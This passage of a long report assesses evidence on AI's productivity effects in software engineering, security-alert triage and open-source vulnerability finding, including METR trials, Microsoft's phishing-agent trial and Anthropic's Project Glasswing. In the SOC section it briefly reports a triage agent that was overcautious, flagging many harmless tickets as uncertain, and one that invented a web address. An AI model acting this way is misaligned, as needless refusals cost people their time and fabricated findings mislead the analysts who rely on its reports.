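Developers refusing to take part has the same effect. If those who save 40% of their time with AI stay away because they would have to do half their work without it, and those who save 5% sign up, the trial will measure 5%. METR says more developers refused than before. But it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some may have refused for that reason. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

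Two more problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers did not finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the most laborious tasks, the group without AI was left with mainly quick ones while the group with AI kept both kinds, which would make AI look slower than it is. METR's correction for difficulty removes this bias only to the extent that developers correctly forecast which tasks would be laborious. Agents also made time hard to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. A developer who worked on two tasks side by side for an hour and recorded an hour for each would report two hours of work instead of one.

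The argument that the trial missed the largest gains depends on developers knowing where AI helps them, and in the first trial they did not. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's analysis of the published data, partly tests whether they do. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore had some predictive value, but the gains were far smaller than developers had forecast.

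TFD also roughly estimates what the trial missed. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that they would have gained about as much as the best cases in the data, which gives a speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large figure, so the true average could be far above 20% only if the missing developers differed greatly from everyone who took part. That is possible, since METR was probably missing the heaviest users of agents.

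*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, June 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found contradictory evidence on whether AI raises or lowers productivity and by how much.

### Three speed-ups for one developer

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and they reported far larger gains than either trial had measured. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. For March 2025, when the first trial was under way, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable.

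METR gives reasons to doubt these answers. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

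Even honest and accurate answers can differ widely, because "how much faster" has several meanings. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes between the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value.

A developer used to fix eight bugs in an eight-hour day, each worth one point to the employer. With AI, a fix takes 48 minutes instead of an hour, and a small internal tool worth 1.5 points takes one hour to build instead of ten. The developer now spends four hours fixing five bugs and four hours building four tools.

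| Measure | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | the eight fixes would now take 6.4 hours instead of 8 | 1.25 |
| New tasks | the day's work would have taken 45 hours by hand | 5.6 |
| Value | 11 points instead of 8 | 1.4 |

A developer asked about speed will probably think of the tasks done that day, which gives a figure of 5.6, but the employer cares about the figure of 1.4. Trials that use developers' own task lists measure a figure between the old-task and new-task ones, because people used to AI make different lists.

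METR's analysis of its own staff shows how large the new-task figure can get. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

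METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, work the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The AI model also tended to give longer estimates than people did. Epoch AI, a research group that has used AI models to estimate engineers' effort in a similar way, also treats its result as an upper limit on the time saved.

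Some programmers have become less enthusiastic about AI tools even as the tools have improved. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (October 2026) described a survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week had dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The actual savings may not have shrunk, because the respondents may have become better at estimating them or may have been different people. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering managers reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, which suggests that some of the checking falls on people other than the developer who saves the time.

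### The review queue

At most companies, someone other than the author reviews a code change before it goes into use. If AI speeds up writing but not reviewing, changes pile up waiting for review.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked AI's effect from the first line of code to the finished product. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same months at firms that had not, and attributed the difference to AI. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

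Coding assistants, which suggest code as the programmer types, had small effects, but firms that adopted agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. To measure the benefit to firms, Chen and Stratton counted finished items in Jira, a system where teams list the bugs and features they are working on. An item closes only when the code goes into use. The number of closed items rose slightly, by an amount they could not distinguish from zero, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that the items had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain, and no detectable change in the number of staff.

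Code review accounts for much of the shortfall in output after programmers start using AI agents. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments on each change. The Faros AI logs fit this pattern.

A review queue can slow down badly while the reviewers still have time to spare. In a simple queueing model, changes arrive at random, vary randomly in length and wait for one reviewer. The average time from submission to decision is 1 ÷ (c − a) weeks, where c is the number of changes the reviewer can handle in a week and a is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 100 and 80 arrivals, a change takes a twentieth of a week, or two working hours. If AI raises arrivals by 23%, to 98.4, the average rises to 1 ÷ 1.6 of a week, or 25 working hours, even though the reviewer can still keep up. Chen and Stratton also found that reviews took longer,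 which lowers c and lengthens the wait further.

A team can shorten the review queue by having more people review, but that uses up the hours AI freed. It can also review less carefully, which looks like a productivity gain until the errors reach users.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has found signs of such errors in its surveys. According to its 2025 findings, as summarized by Sev (2026) in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, 90% of developers used AI at work and over 80% felt more productive. Teams that used more AI delivered more changes, but more of their releases failed or needed unplanned repairs. DORA's Nathen Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, calls code review a bottleneck that engineering managers need to move beyond.

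DORA seems to disagree with Chen and Stratton about whether firms deliver more. The disagreement may be small, since the Jellyfish data are consistent with a rise of up to 12%. DORA also relies on what people report about their teams, and the METR trials give reason to discount such reports when they concern AI.

DORA's main conclusion is that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so a team with good testing gains more than one with a chaotic process. It recommends making changes small and easy to undo. Small changes are quicker to review, and when one breaks something, the team has less code to search. But AI encourages long changes by making them easy to write.

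In May 2026 DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. According to *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, the report describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months, after which output rises. This dip is far shorter than the one in the J-curve economists use to explain years of weak national productivity figures. If it is typical, it does not explain why a company would still see no gain a year after adopting AI.

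### The agents of late 2026

Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and METR's second trial tested tools from 2025. AI models have improved a great deal since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR has since tried a trial design that avoids the refusals. In a pilot published on November 30, 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, all participants had AI and the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

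Because no one had to work without AI, participants had no reason to withhold tasks or decline to take part. But this meant METR had no comparison with unaided work, so the 1.8 figure measures only the improvement from one model to another and cannot be added to the 2025 results to give a total. The task also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can time a script and see at once whether a change helped. A developer fixing a ten-year-old project that other people will maintain rarely has such a clear measure of success.

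Even the strongest models need supervision on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The gains may be larger inside AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

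InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of code changes that passed review and were merged into the music service's product each month. Spotify then had to review its quality and reliability controls, and it changed how it tests and monitors software, undoes faulty releases and prioritizes work. The number of merged changes measures activity, so it doesn't measure how much more Spotify's listeners got.

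## Sorting security alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks. Since long before generative AI, its analysts have faced a review queue much like the one that builds up when programmers adopt AI agents. Monitoring software raises an alert whenever network activity matches a rule, and most of the activity it flags is harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic titled their 2022 study of analysts' views on security alarms *99% False Positives*.

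### What an analyst does with an alert

Alert triage means deciding which alerts need action and which to close. Entry-level analysts do most of it and pass doubtful cases to senior colleagues. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) describe a typical case from a university security operations center where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. A computer on the network had contacted a server that a detection rule linked to malware. To settle such a case, an analyst has to check the server's reputation, search two sets of logs for the internal address behind the connection, match the address to a device and find the device's owner. Here 17 of 95 antivirus engines had flagged the server's domain, so the computer was probably infected. The analyst then writes a report, with screenshots as evidence, and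 files it with the alert's ticket.

Little of this work requires judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same SOC, reports that analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results. AI can do these lookups, so it could speed up a large share of the job. A SOC also usually has other work to fill the time saved. The security company Vectra AI estimated in 2023 that 67% of incidents, which are groups of related alerts, go unresolved.

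Some of the delay is outside the analyst's control. For *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (2026), Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues spent six months in a company's security operations center, where one analyst complained about losing time waiting for users to confirm that suspicious activity was their own. AI can't speed up a reply from a colleague in another time zone, but it did help analysts write better log searches, which sometimes made it unnecessary to ask.

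### Microsoft's phishing trial

Companies ask their staff to report suspicious emails, and a large firm may receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week. A few of these emails are phishing attempts, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to steal a password or plant malware. Most of the rest are newsletters and other ordinary mail. Microsoft sells an AI agent that reads each reported email, labels it malicious or harmless, and briefly explains why.

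In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent on 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, where Bono works, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the emails the agent had flagged before the others, along with its verdict and reason for each, and were told how often its verdicts are right. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had set it.

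The emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts examined 93 of them and judged 11 malicious. The agent had sorted all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 might carry a "harmless" verdict and the reason the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each analyst got 25 emails: four threats correctly flagged, 19 harmless emails correctly cleared, one threat wrongly cleared and one harmless email wrongly flagged. An agent with that record has 80% recall (the share of threats it catches) and 80% precision (the share of its alarms that are real). Microsoft has measured similar accuracy on large samples.

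Analysts earned up to $85, depending on how their speed and accuracy ranked against other analysts'. They got four times as many points for recognizing a threat as for clearing a harmless email.

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many threats per minute, but nobody in the trial worked 6.5 times as fast. Everyone reviewed all 25 emails, and the aware group took 50.5 minutes on average, against 56.9 for the control group, a saving of 11%. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but nobody can judge 25 emails in under a minute.) Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time.

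The larger figure comes from a calculation. In normal use, Microsoft's product closes every email that the agent judges harmless, and analysts see only the flagged ones. Bono used the times and error rates from the trial to work out how many threats analysts would find under that rule:

**threats found per minute = threats as a share of the queue × share of them the analyst recognizes ÷ minutes per email**

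In the control group, 11.8% of emails were threats, analysts recognized 79% of them, and each email took about 2.3 minutes. Analysts therefore found about 0.04 threats a minute, or one every 25 minutes. If a faultless agent removes the harmless emails, the share of threats in the queue rises from 11.8% to 100%, which alone multiplies that rate by 8.5 without anyone working faster. Analysts also recognized a few more of the threats when they saw the agent's verdict (88%), but they spent longer on each one. Overall, the rate rises by a factor of 6.5, to about one threat every four minutes.

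Bono repeated the calculation for the blind group, which saw no verdicts, and about 83% of the gain remained. The other 17% came from analysts seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

The gain depends heavily on the queue and on the agent's accuracy:

| | 12% of emails are threats | 20% are threats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes no errors | 6.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Agent's precision and recall are 80% | 5.0 times | 3.1 times |

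The gain in threats found per minute shrinks as threats become more common because the agent has fewer harmless emails to remove. When 30% of emails are threats, analysts find 2.0 to 2.6 times as many per minute with the agent as without it. Since Microsoft's own measurements put the agent's accuracy near 80%, a 5.0-fold gain is more realistic than a 6.5-fold gain for a queue like the one in the trial.

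The formula leaves out the agent's recall. An agent that wrongly cleared half of all threats would score as well as one that cleared none, as long as their alarms were equally reliable, because the formula doesn't count threats that never reach an analyst.

### Threats that the agent clears

The trial also measured how far analysts followed the agent when it was wrong:

| Type of email | What analysts did | Saw the verdict | Control group |
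|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, correctly flagged | recognized it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | called it a threat | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | closed it | 86% | 65% |
| Threat, wrongly cleared | missed it | 46% | 17% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Analysts with the agent examined its alarms about as critically as the control group did, and spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. But they trusted its clearances, so they missed nearly three times as many of the threats it had wrongly cleared.

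Automation bias, which researchers have also measured in medical diagnosis, mainly leads analysts sorting security alerts to accept the AI's clearances too readily. The reason may be effort, since an analyst who doubts a clearance has to investigate it instead of moving on to the next email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work.

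Bono argues that if analysts mostly agree with the agent's clearances anyway, having them read the cleared emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection, so the agent should close those emails by itself. Many SOCs also find so few threats per hour in reported mail that they can't justify the staff to read it all. Without automatic closing, they might leave most reports unread.

Automatic closing is even worse for the threats that the agent misses. Analysts working without AI miss 17% of these threats, and analysts who see the agent's verdict miss 46%, but no analyst can catch a threat in an email that the agent has closed.

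By a rough calculation, analysts who recheck the emails the agent clears spend two hours for each threat they catch. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 118 of them threats, and the agent has a recall and precision of 80%. It clears 882 emails, including 24 threats. At 1.8 minutes each, analysts who see the agent's verdicts need about 26 hours to read the cleared emails, and they catch 13 of the 24 threats. Analysts wrongly called 14% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, so they also raise about 120 false alarms that someone has to follow up.

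Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does. The employee who reported it was already suspicious, but colleagues may have received the same message, and one stolen password can let an attacker into the network. If even a small fraction of missed emails end that way, two hours per threat is time well spent. An agent with a recall of 95% would wrongly clear only six threats, and finding about three of them would still take 26 hours, or eight hours per threat. Bono tested the agent before its general release and expects later versions to be more accurate.

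Bono also argues that the agent's gains come without any loss of protection, but the data do not establish this. If the agent catches 80% of threats and analysts recognize 88% of those, the SOC catches 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono puts the loss at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But one aim of the trial was to find out whether recall stays within about 3 points of manual work, and with five threats per analyst, the trial is too small to show that it does.

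The planted errors could bias the result the other way. Bono made them from threats that the agent had recognized. The threats it really misses are probably more convincing and might fool more of the control group too, so the true gap could be narrower than the measured one between 17% and 46%.

Automatic closing also makes it harder to measure how well the agent works. A SOC that never reopens closed emails learns that the agent missed a threat only when an attack succeeds, and perhaps not even then. To estimate the agent's recall, people would have to check a random sample of closed emails, and the sample would have to be large because missed threats are rare.

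### Eight tickets, each done twice

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built an AI agent that does the lookups for a ticket and drafts the report. To test it, two researchers split eight real tickets and worked each one twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They alternated which method came first, because an alert is quicker to investigate the second time.

| Order | Total time by hand | Total time with AI | Saving |
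|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| AI first (4 tickets) | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |

Banstola and colleagues report an average saving of about 40%, though the totals for all eight tickets give 36%. The saving depended heavily on which method the researchers used first. When they started by hand, the run with AI benefited from both the tool and what they had already learned. When they started with AI, familiarity helped the manual run and almost cancelled the tool's advantage.

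The two effects can be separated if familiarity helps equally in both orders. Let *a* be the factor by which AI changes the time and *f* the factor for seeing a ticket a second time. Then:

- by hand first: a × f = 0.44
- AI first: a ÷ f = 0.96

Multiplying the two equations gives a² = 0.42, so a is about 0.65. Dividing them gives f² = 0.45, so f is about 0.67. AI saved about 35% of the time, and having seen the ticket before saved about 33%.

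A simpler check is to compare only the first attempts, when nobody had seen the ticket before. These took 15.9 minutes on average by hand and 10.0 with AI, which is 37% less. But the two averages come from different tickets, with four in each group, so one hard ticket can change the result a lot. Ticket 6 took 14 minutes 47 seconds with AI because a researcher had to decode some network traffic by hand. Without that ticket, the time saved rises to 47%.

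Banstola and colleagues attribute that slow ticket to the order of the runs, since the researcher already knew how to decode the traffic by the time of the manual run. They are probably right, but the same reasoning applies to the four tickets that the researchers first did by hand, which account for 96% of the time saved.

Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the people who tested the tool had also built it, a weakness that recalculating the results can't fix. The testers knew how to prompt the tool and had reason to hope it would do well. The speed figures also don't measure whether the answers were right. On one ticket, the agent mistook a web request for an attack on a database and recommended isolating the computer. After an analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, the request turned out to be for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name.

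For the later study, the researchers gave the agent to experienced analysts at the same SOC and examined 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. The three heaviest users estimated that they saved 30% to 50% of their time. Nobody had timed them without the agent, so these estimates depend on how long they thought a ticket used to take. One had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. With the agent, this analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes and still reported saving 10 minutes per ticket. The recorded times included interruptions, so the actual working time was shorter. Even so, the analysts' impressions need the same caution as those of the programmers in METR's trials.

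In the first four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent on only three tickets. Its drafts contained the right results from the right tools, but only as text, which a language model can invent. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which made its findings easier to check, though no better than before. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the agent on 48% of tickets.

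Analysts used some or all of the agent's draft in 91% of reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. Most of the disagreements arose because the agent was too cautious. It marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. In 15 of those 26, a device had used a kind of encrypted tunnel that generally looks suspicious but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own equipment.

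The counts published by Banstola and colleagues also imply that analysts closed as harmless all 38 tickets that the agent had called harmless. The agent may have been right each time, but no independent analyst rechecked the tickets. Microsoft's trial suggests that people are least likely to disagree with an AI when it wrongly calls a threat harmless. The analysts did stay alert in other respects, and one asked where a web address came from and found that the agent had made it up.

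### Live operations and a vendor's benchmark

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied how adopting Security Copilot affected Microsoft's customers. The tool summarizes incidents and suggests responses but leaves the decision to the analyst. All three work at Microsoft. They compared 89 organizations that had adopted the tool with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. For each incident, they measured the time from when an analyst opened it to when someone marked it resolved.

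In the first month after adoption, resolution times at the adopting organizations rose 3% relative to the others, and in the second month they fell 13%, but neither change was statistically significant. From the third month they were 30% shorter, which was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the true saving could plausibly be anything from less than 1% to about 50%. Most of Bono, Grana and Xu's alternative analyses gave savings of 23% to 34%, though one of them was clearly not significant.

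The findings may mean that organizations need time to learn Copilot, but other explanations also fit. A security operations center that receives a bigger budget may buy Copilot and hire analysts in the same quarter, and the organizations that expect to gain the most are the most likely to buy it. Time to resolution also doesn't measure whether the resolution was correct, so the average can fall when an analyst closes a real attack as harmless after five minutes.

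A 30% cut in time would let a team resolve about 1.4 times as many incidents, far below the factor of 6.5 in the phishing trial. Most of the difference arises because Copilot speeds up the investigation of each incident, whereas the phishing agent removes most items from the queue.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had 148 SOC and incident response staff investigate two simulated alerts, and randomly assigned some of them to use a product from Dropzone AI. According to its report, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), those with AI finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives accuracy on the first alert as 97% with AI and 86% without it, and on the second as 85% and 81%. Those are relative improvements of 13% and 5%, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same measure.

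*Beyond the Hype*, Dropzone AI's download page for the study, promises "independent data" with no vendor spin, but it also says that Dropzone AI was a partner in the work. Random assignment makes the speed result better evidence than a customer testimonial. But both alerts in the test were of a kind where a human has to confirm a malicious finding, so the test left out the false alarms that take up most of an analyst's day. It also could not measure how often analysts go along with the AI when it wrongly clears an alert.

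### What security teams report

Three surveys from 2026 asked staff in security operations centers (SOCs) about AI, and the published figures for all three come from companies with something to sell. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) presents a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a training company. Results from a report by SOC-CMM, a scheme for rating SOC maturity, appeared in an article that the vendor Conifers contributed to The Hacker News. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) summarizes a survey by the research firm Omdia.

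| Survey | Who answered | Main result on AI | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | 444 practitioners | 79% use AI, 36% as a defined part of their work | The security company Horizon3.ai sponsored it; SANS sells courses for analysts |
| SOC-CMM | About 200 SOCs | 10% get excellent value, 19% good, 71% some or none | Conifers, which publicized the figures, sells AI for SOCs |
| Omdia | 500 security professionals | 97% report positive outcomes | Rapid7, which commissioned it, sells security products and services |

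The Omdia and SOC-CMM results may both be true, even though they seem to conflict. A SOC that saves a few minutes a day can report a "positive outcome" to Omdia and "some value" to SOC-CMM. Neither figure measures time or accuracy. The 71% also combines SOCs that gain a little with SOCs that gain nothing, so it is less damning than it sounds.

Conifers blames the low scores on how SOCs fit their tools together, arguing that AI speeds up each stage of the work, such as detection or investigation, without improving the handoffs between them. This is plausible and resembles the bottleneck software firms face in code review. But Conifers sells a product that connects the stages, and the survey shows only that SOCs that bought ready-made AI and changed nothing reported the least value. Those SOCs may simply be less experienced.

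Crowley worries less about the tools than about analysts who trust them too readily. In 43% of SOCs, people use AI outside any defined workflow, often without agreed ways of checking its output. Most SOCs would also struggle to notice a decline in quality. For ten years, the measure they have reported most often is the number of incidents handled, which rises when an AI closes more alerts, even if it closes them wrongly.

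Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI, compared vendors' promises with practice, using more than 30 vendor briefings, interviews with people who run the tools, and comments on Reddit and Discord. They found that many buyers are in "pilot purgatory", according to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*. A trial leads to a small deployment that never spreads to more important work. AI gathers information and writes summaries, while people keep making the decisions. The research firm Gartner estimated in 2025 that only 1% to 5% of the market had adopted AI agents for SOCs. That is compatible with the 79% in the SANS survey, which counts anyone who uses an AI tool at work. A newer Gartner forecast is that 70% of SOCs will try AI agents and 15% will see results. Prophet Security's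 *Most AI SOC Agents Won't Deliver on Their Promises* uses this forecast to advertise the company's own products.

Chuvakin objects that a claim such as "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything, because vendors rarely say what they compared or under what conditions. A better claim would specify the type of alert, the setting and the time to a verdict, so that a buyer could check it.

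Accuracy can mislead when nearly all alerts are harmless. One practitioner on Reddit gave a language model 348 alerts known to be harmless and one invented attack. The model classified 71% of the alerts correctly, but it called obviously harmless alerts malicious and missed the attack. A program that closed every alert without reading it would have been right 99.7% of the time and missed the same attack. A buyer therefore needs to know recall (the share of attacks caught) and the number of false alarms separately.

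The figure vendors most like to cite is the cut in the number of alerts that reach people. Merlin Gillespie, the chief technology officer of the security firm Cybanetix, warns that if nobody can trace why the AI dropped an alert, a smaller queue may mean that it is filtering out real signals. He has also seen an AI's alarming conclusion unsettle a team even though the data pointed to something harmless.

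### Security jobs

There is little evidence so far that AI has led to job cuts in security teams, and none of the three surveys measured them. In the Omdia survey, 95% said AI was helping with staff shortages, which suggests that most teams see it as a way to cope with having too few people. The 69 security executives in Crowley's separate questionnaire named people as the tightest limit on what they could fund, citing caps on headcount, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff. Crowley does not trace the freezes to AI, but AI could still have contributed to them. A manager who expects AI to take over triage may leave a vacancy open, as many of the British executives in the four-country survey planned to do.

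Chuvakin and Rochford do describe one clear case of disruption. A large European company bought an AI-driven monitoring service, which within weeks took over the work of staff who sorted phishing reports and examined email headers. The company reorganized its security team, and its security chief called the transition reactive and wished the company had invested in new positions sooner. In another case, the only security specialist at an American conservation charity replaced a human-run monitoring service with an AI one at about half the price and got deeper investigations. The saving came from a supplier's bill, and no employee lost a job. Gillespie doubts that AI saves money by replacing staff, and says that firms that claim it does tend to move the risk elsewhere.

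AI first takes over the tasks on which beginners learn. The university SOC from the eight-ticket test hires students for triage partly to train them. The researchers gave the agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience, who were more likely to notice its mistakes. Near the end of the study, one of these analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering*, Munshaw's article for the security vendor Sophos, quotes a warning about future professionals who "can supervise AI but can't function without it".

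## Finding software flaws faster than they can be fixed

Besides checking alerts for attacks that may already be under way, defenders can find and fix flaws in their software before an attacker finds them. AI has become very good at finding these flaws. On one academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

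Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public for fear that people would misuse its hacking ability. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Much of the internet runs on open-source code, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it. After six weeks, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than by finding them.

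### From candidate to installed repair

The model produces a candidate, which is a possible flaw. Someone at one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The report goes privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. If they agree that the flaw matters, they write a patch to fix it and release a new version, which users then have to install. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to update.

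One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw, but each device stays exposed until someone installs the patch.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project on a public dashboard. Anthropic has since overwritten the totals for 22 May, but Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded the main ones in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

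| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by a security firm | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of all reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
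| Installed by users | no count | no count |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in just over five months, but the number without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over that time, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws even if Anthropic reported no more.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the 90 days, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. The first reason was weaker by November, when the 90 days had passed for every report sent by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by that date, about 60% of those reports would still have had no patch.

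The patched share probably understates how often valid reports led to patches, though. Most reports went out without review, at the maintainers' request, and some of those describe flaws that are not real. Anthropic does not publish separate patch counts for reviewed and unreviewed reports. Even if every patch had answered a reviewed report, only 34% of reviewed reports would have been patched.

Anthropic also said in May that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Such an average normally covers only flaws that already have a patch, so it would leave out the slowest repairs, which are still unfinished.

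Human review is also a bottleneck. Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 190 candidates a week while the model added about 640, and the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Anthropic has also confirmed many flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

Anthropic has skipped the review for some of its findings, which might seem sensible because 94.2% of the reviewed candidates were real. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October. A month later it counted only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reported flaws turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, and that it had withdrawn some more. Maintainers had therefore received reports of the same flaw more than once. Skipping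 the review saved Anthropic time but left maintainers to do part of the checking.

### The dispute over 217 or 629 fixes

The security company VulnCheck has been the project's most persistent critic. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes, 15 of them made since early September. Garrity also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of known software flaws (CVEs), about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have used only two of these flaws.

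Two days later, the German site KIberblick compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that Garrity had copied the numbers correctly but misread some of them. The 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, which has one entry per finding. The dashboard's 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a patch since receiving the report. KIberblick treats the 217 as a subset of the 629.

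That leaves 412 patched flaws that the ledger does not list as fixed. The two tallies seem to cover the same reports, because the ledger's 4,866 "disclosed" and 217 "fixed" entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The 412 flaws are therefore probably still marked "disclosed" in the ledger.

Anthropic withholds details for a while after a patch, but this delay can explain the whole gap only if it is lasting longer than the usual 45 days. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 fixed ones in the ledger. By 2 November those 421 patches were at least 55 days old, yet the ledger listed only 217 fixes. The public data are not enough to fully reconcile the two counts.

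The larger number is the better estimate of repairs. Garrity's own 442 catalogue entries support this, because maintainers usually publish an entry when they have a fix. By the dashboard's count, patches rose by 208 between September and November, not by 15.

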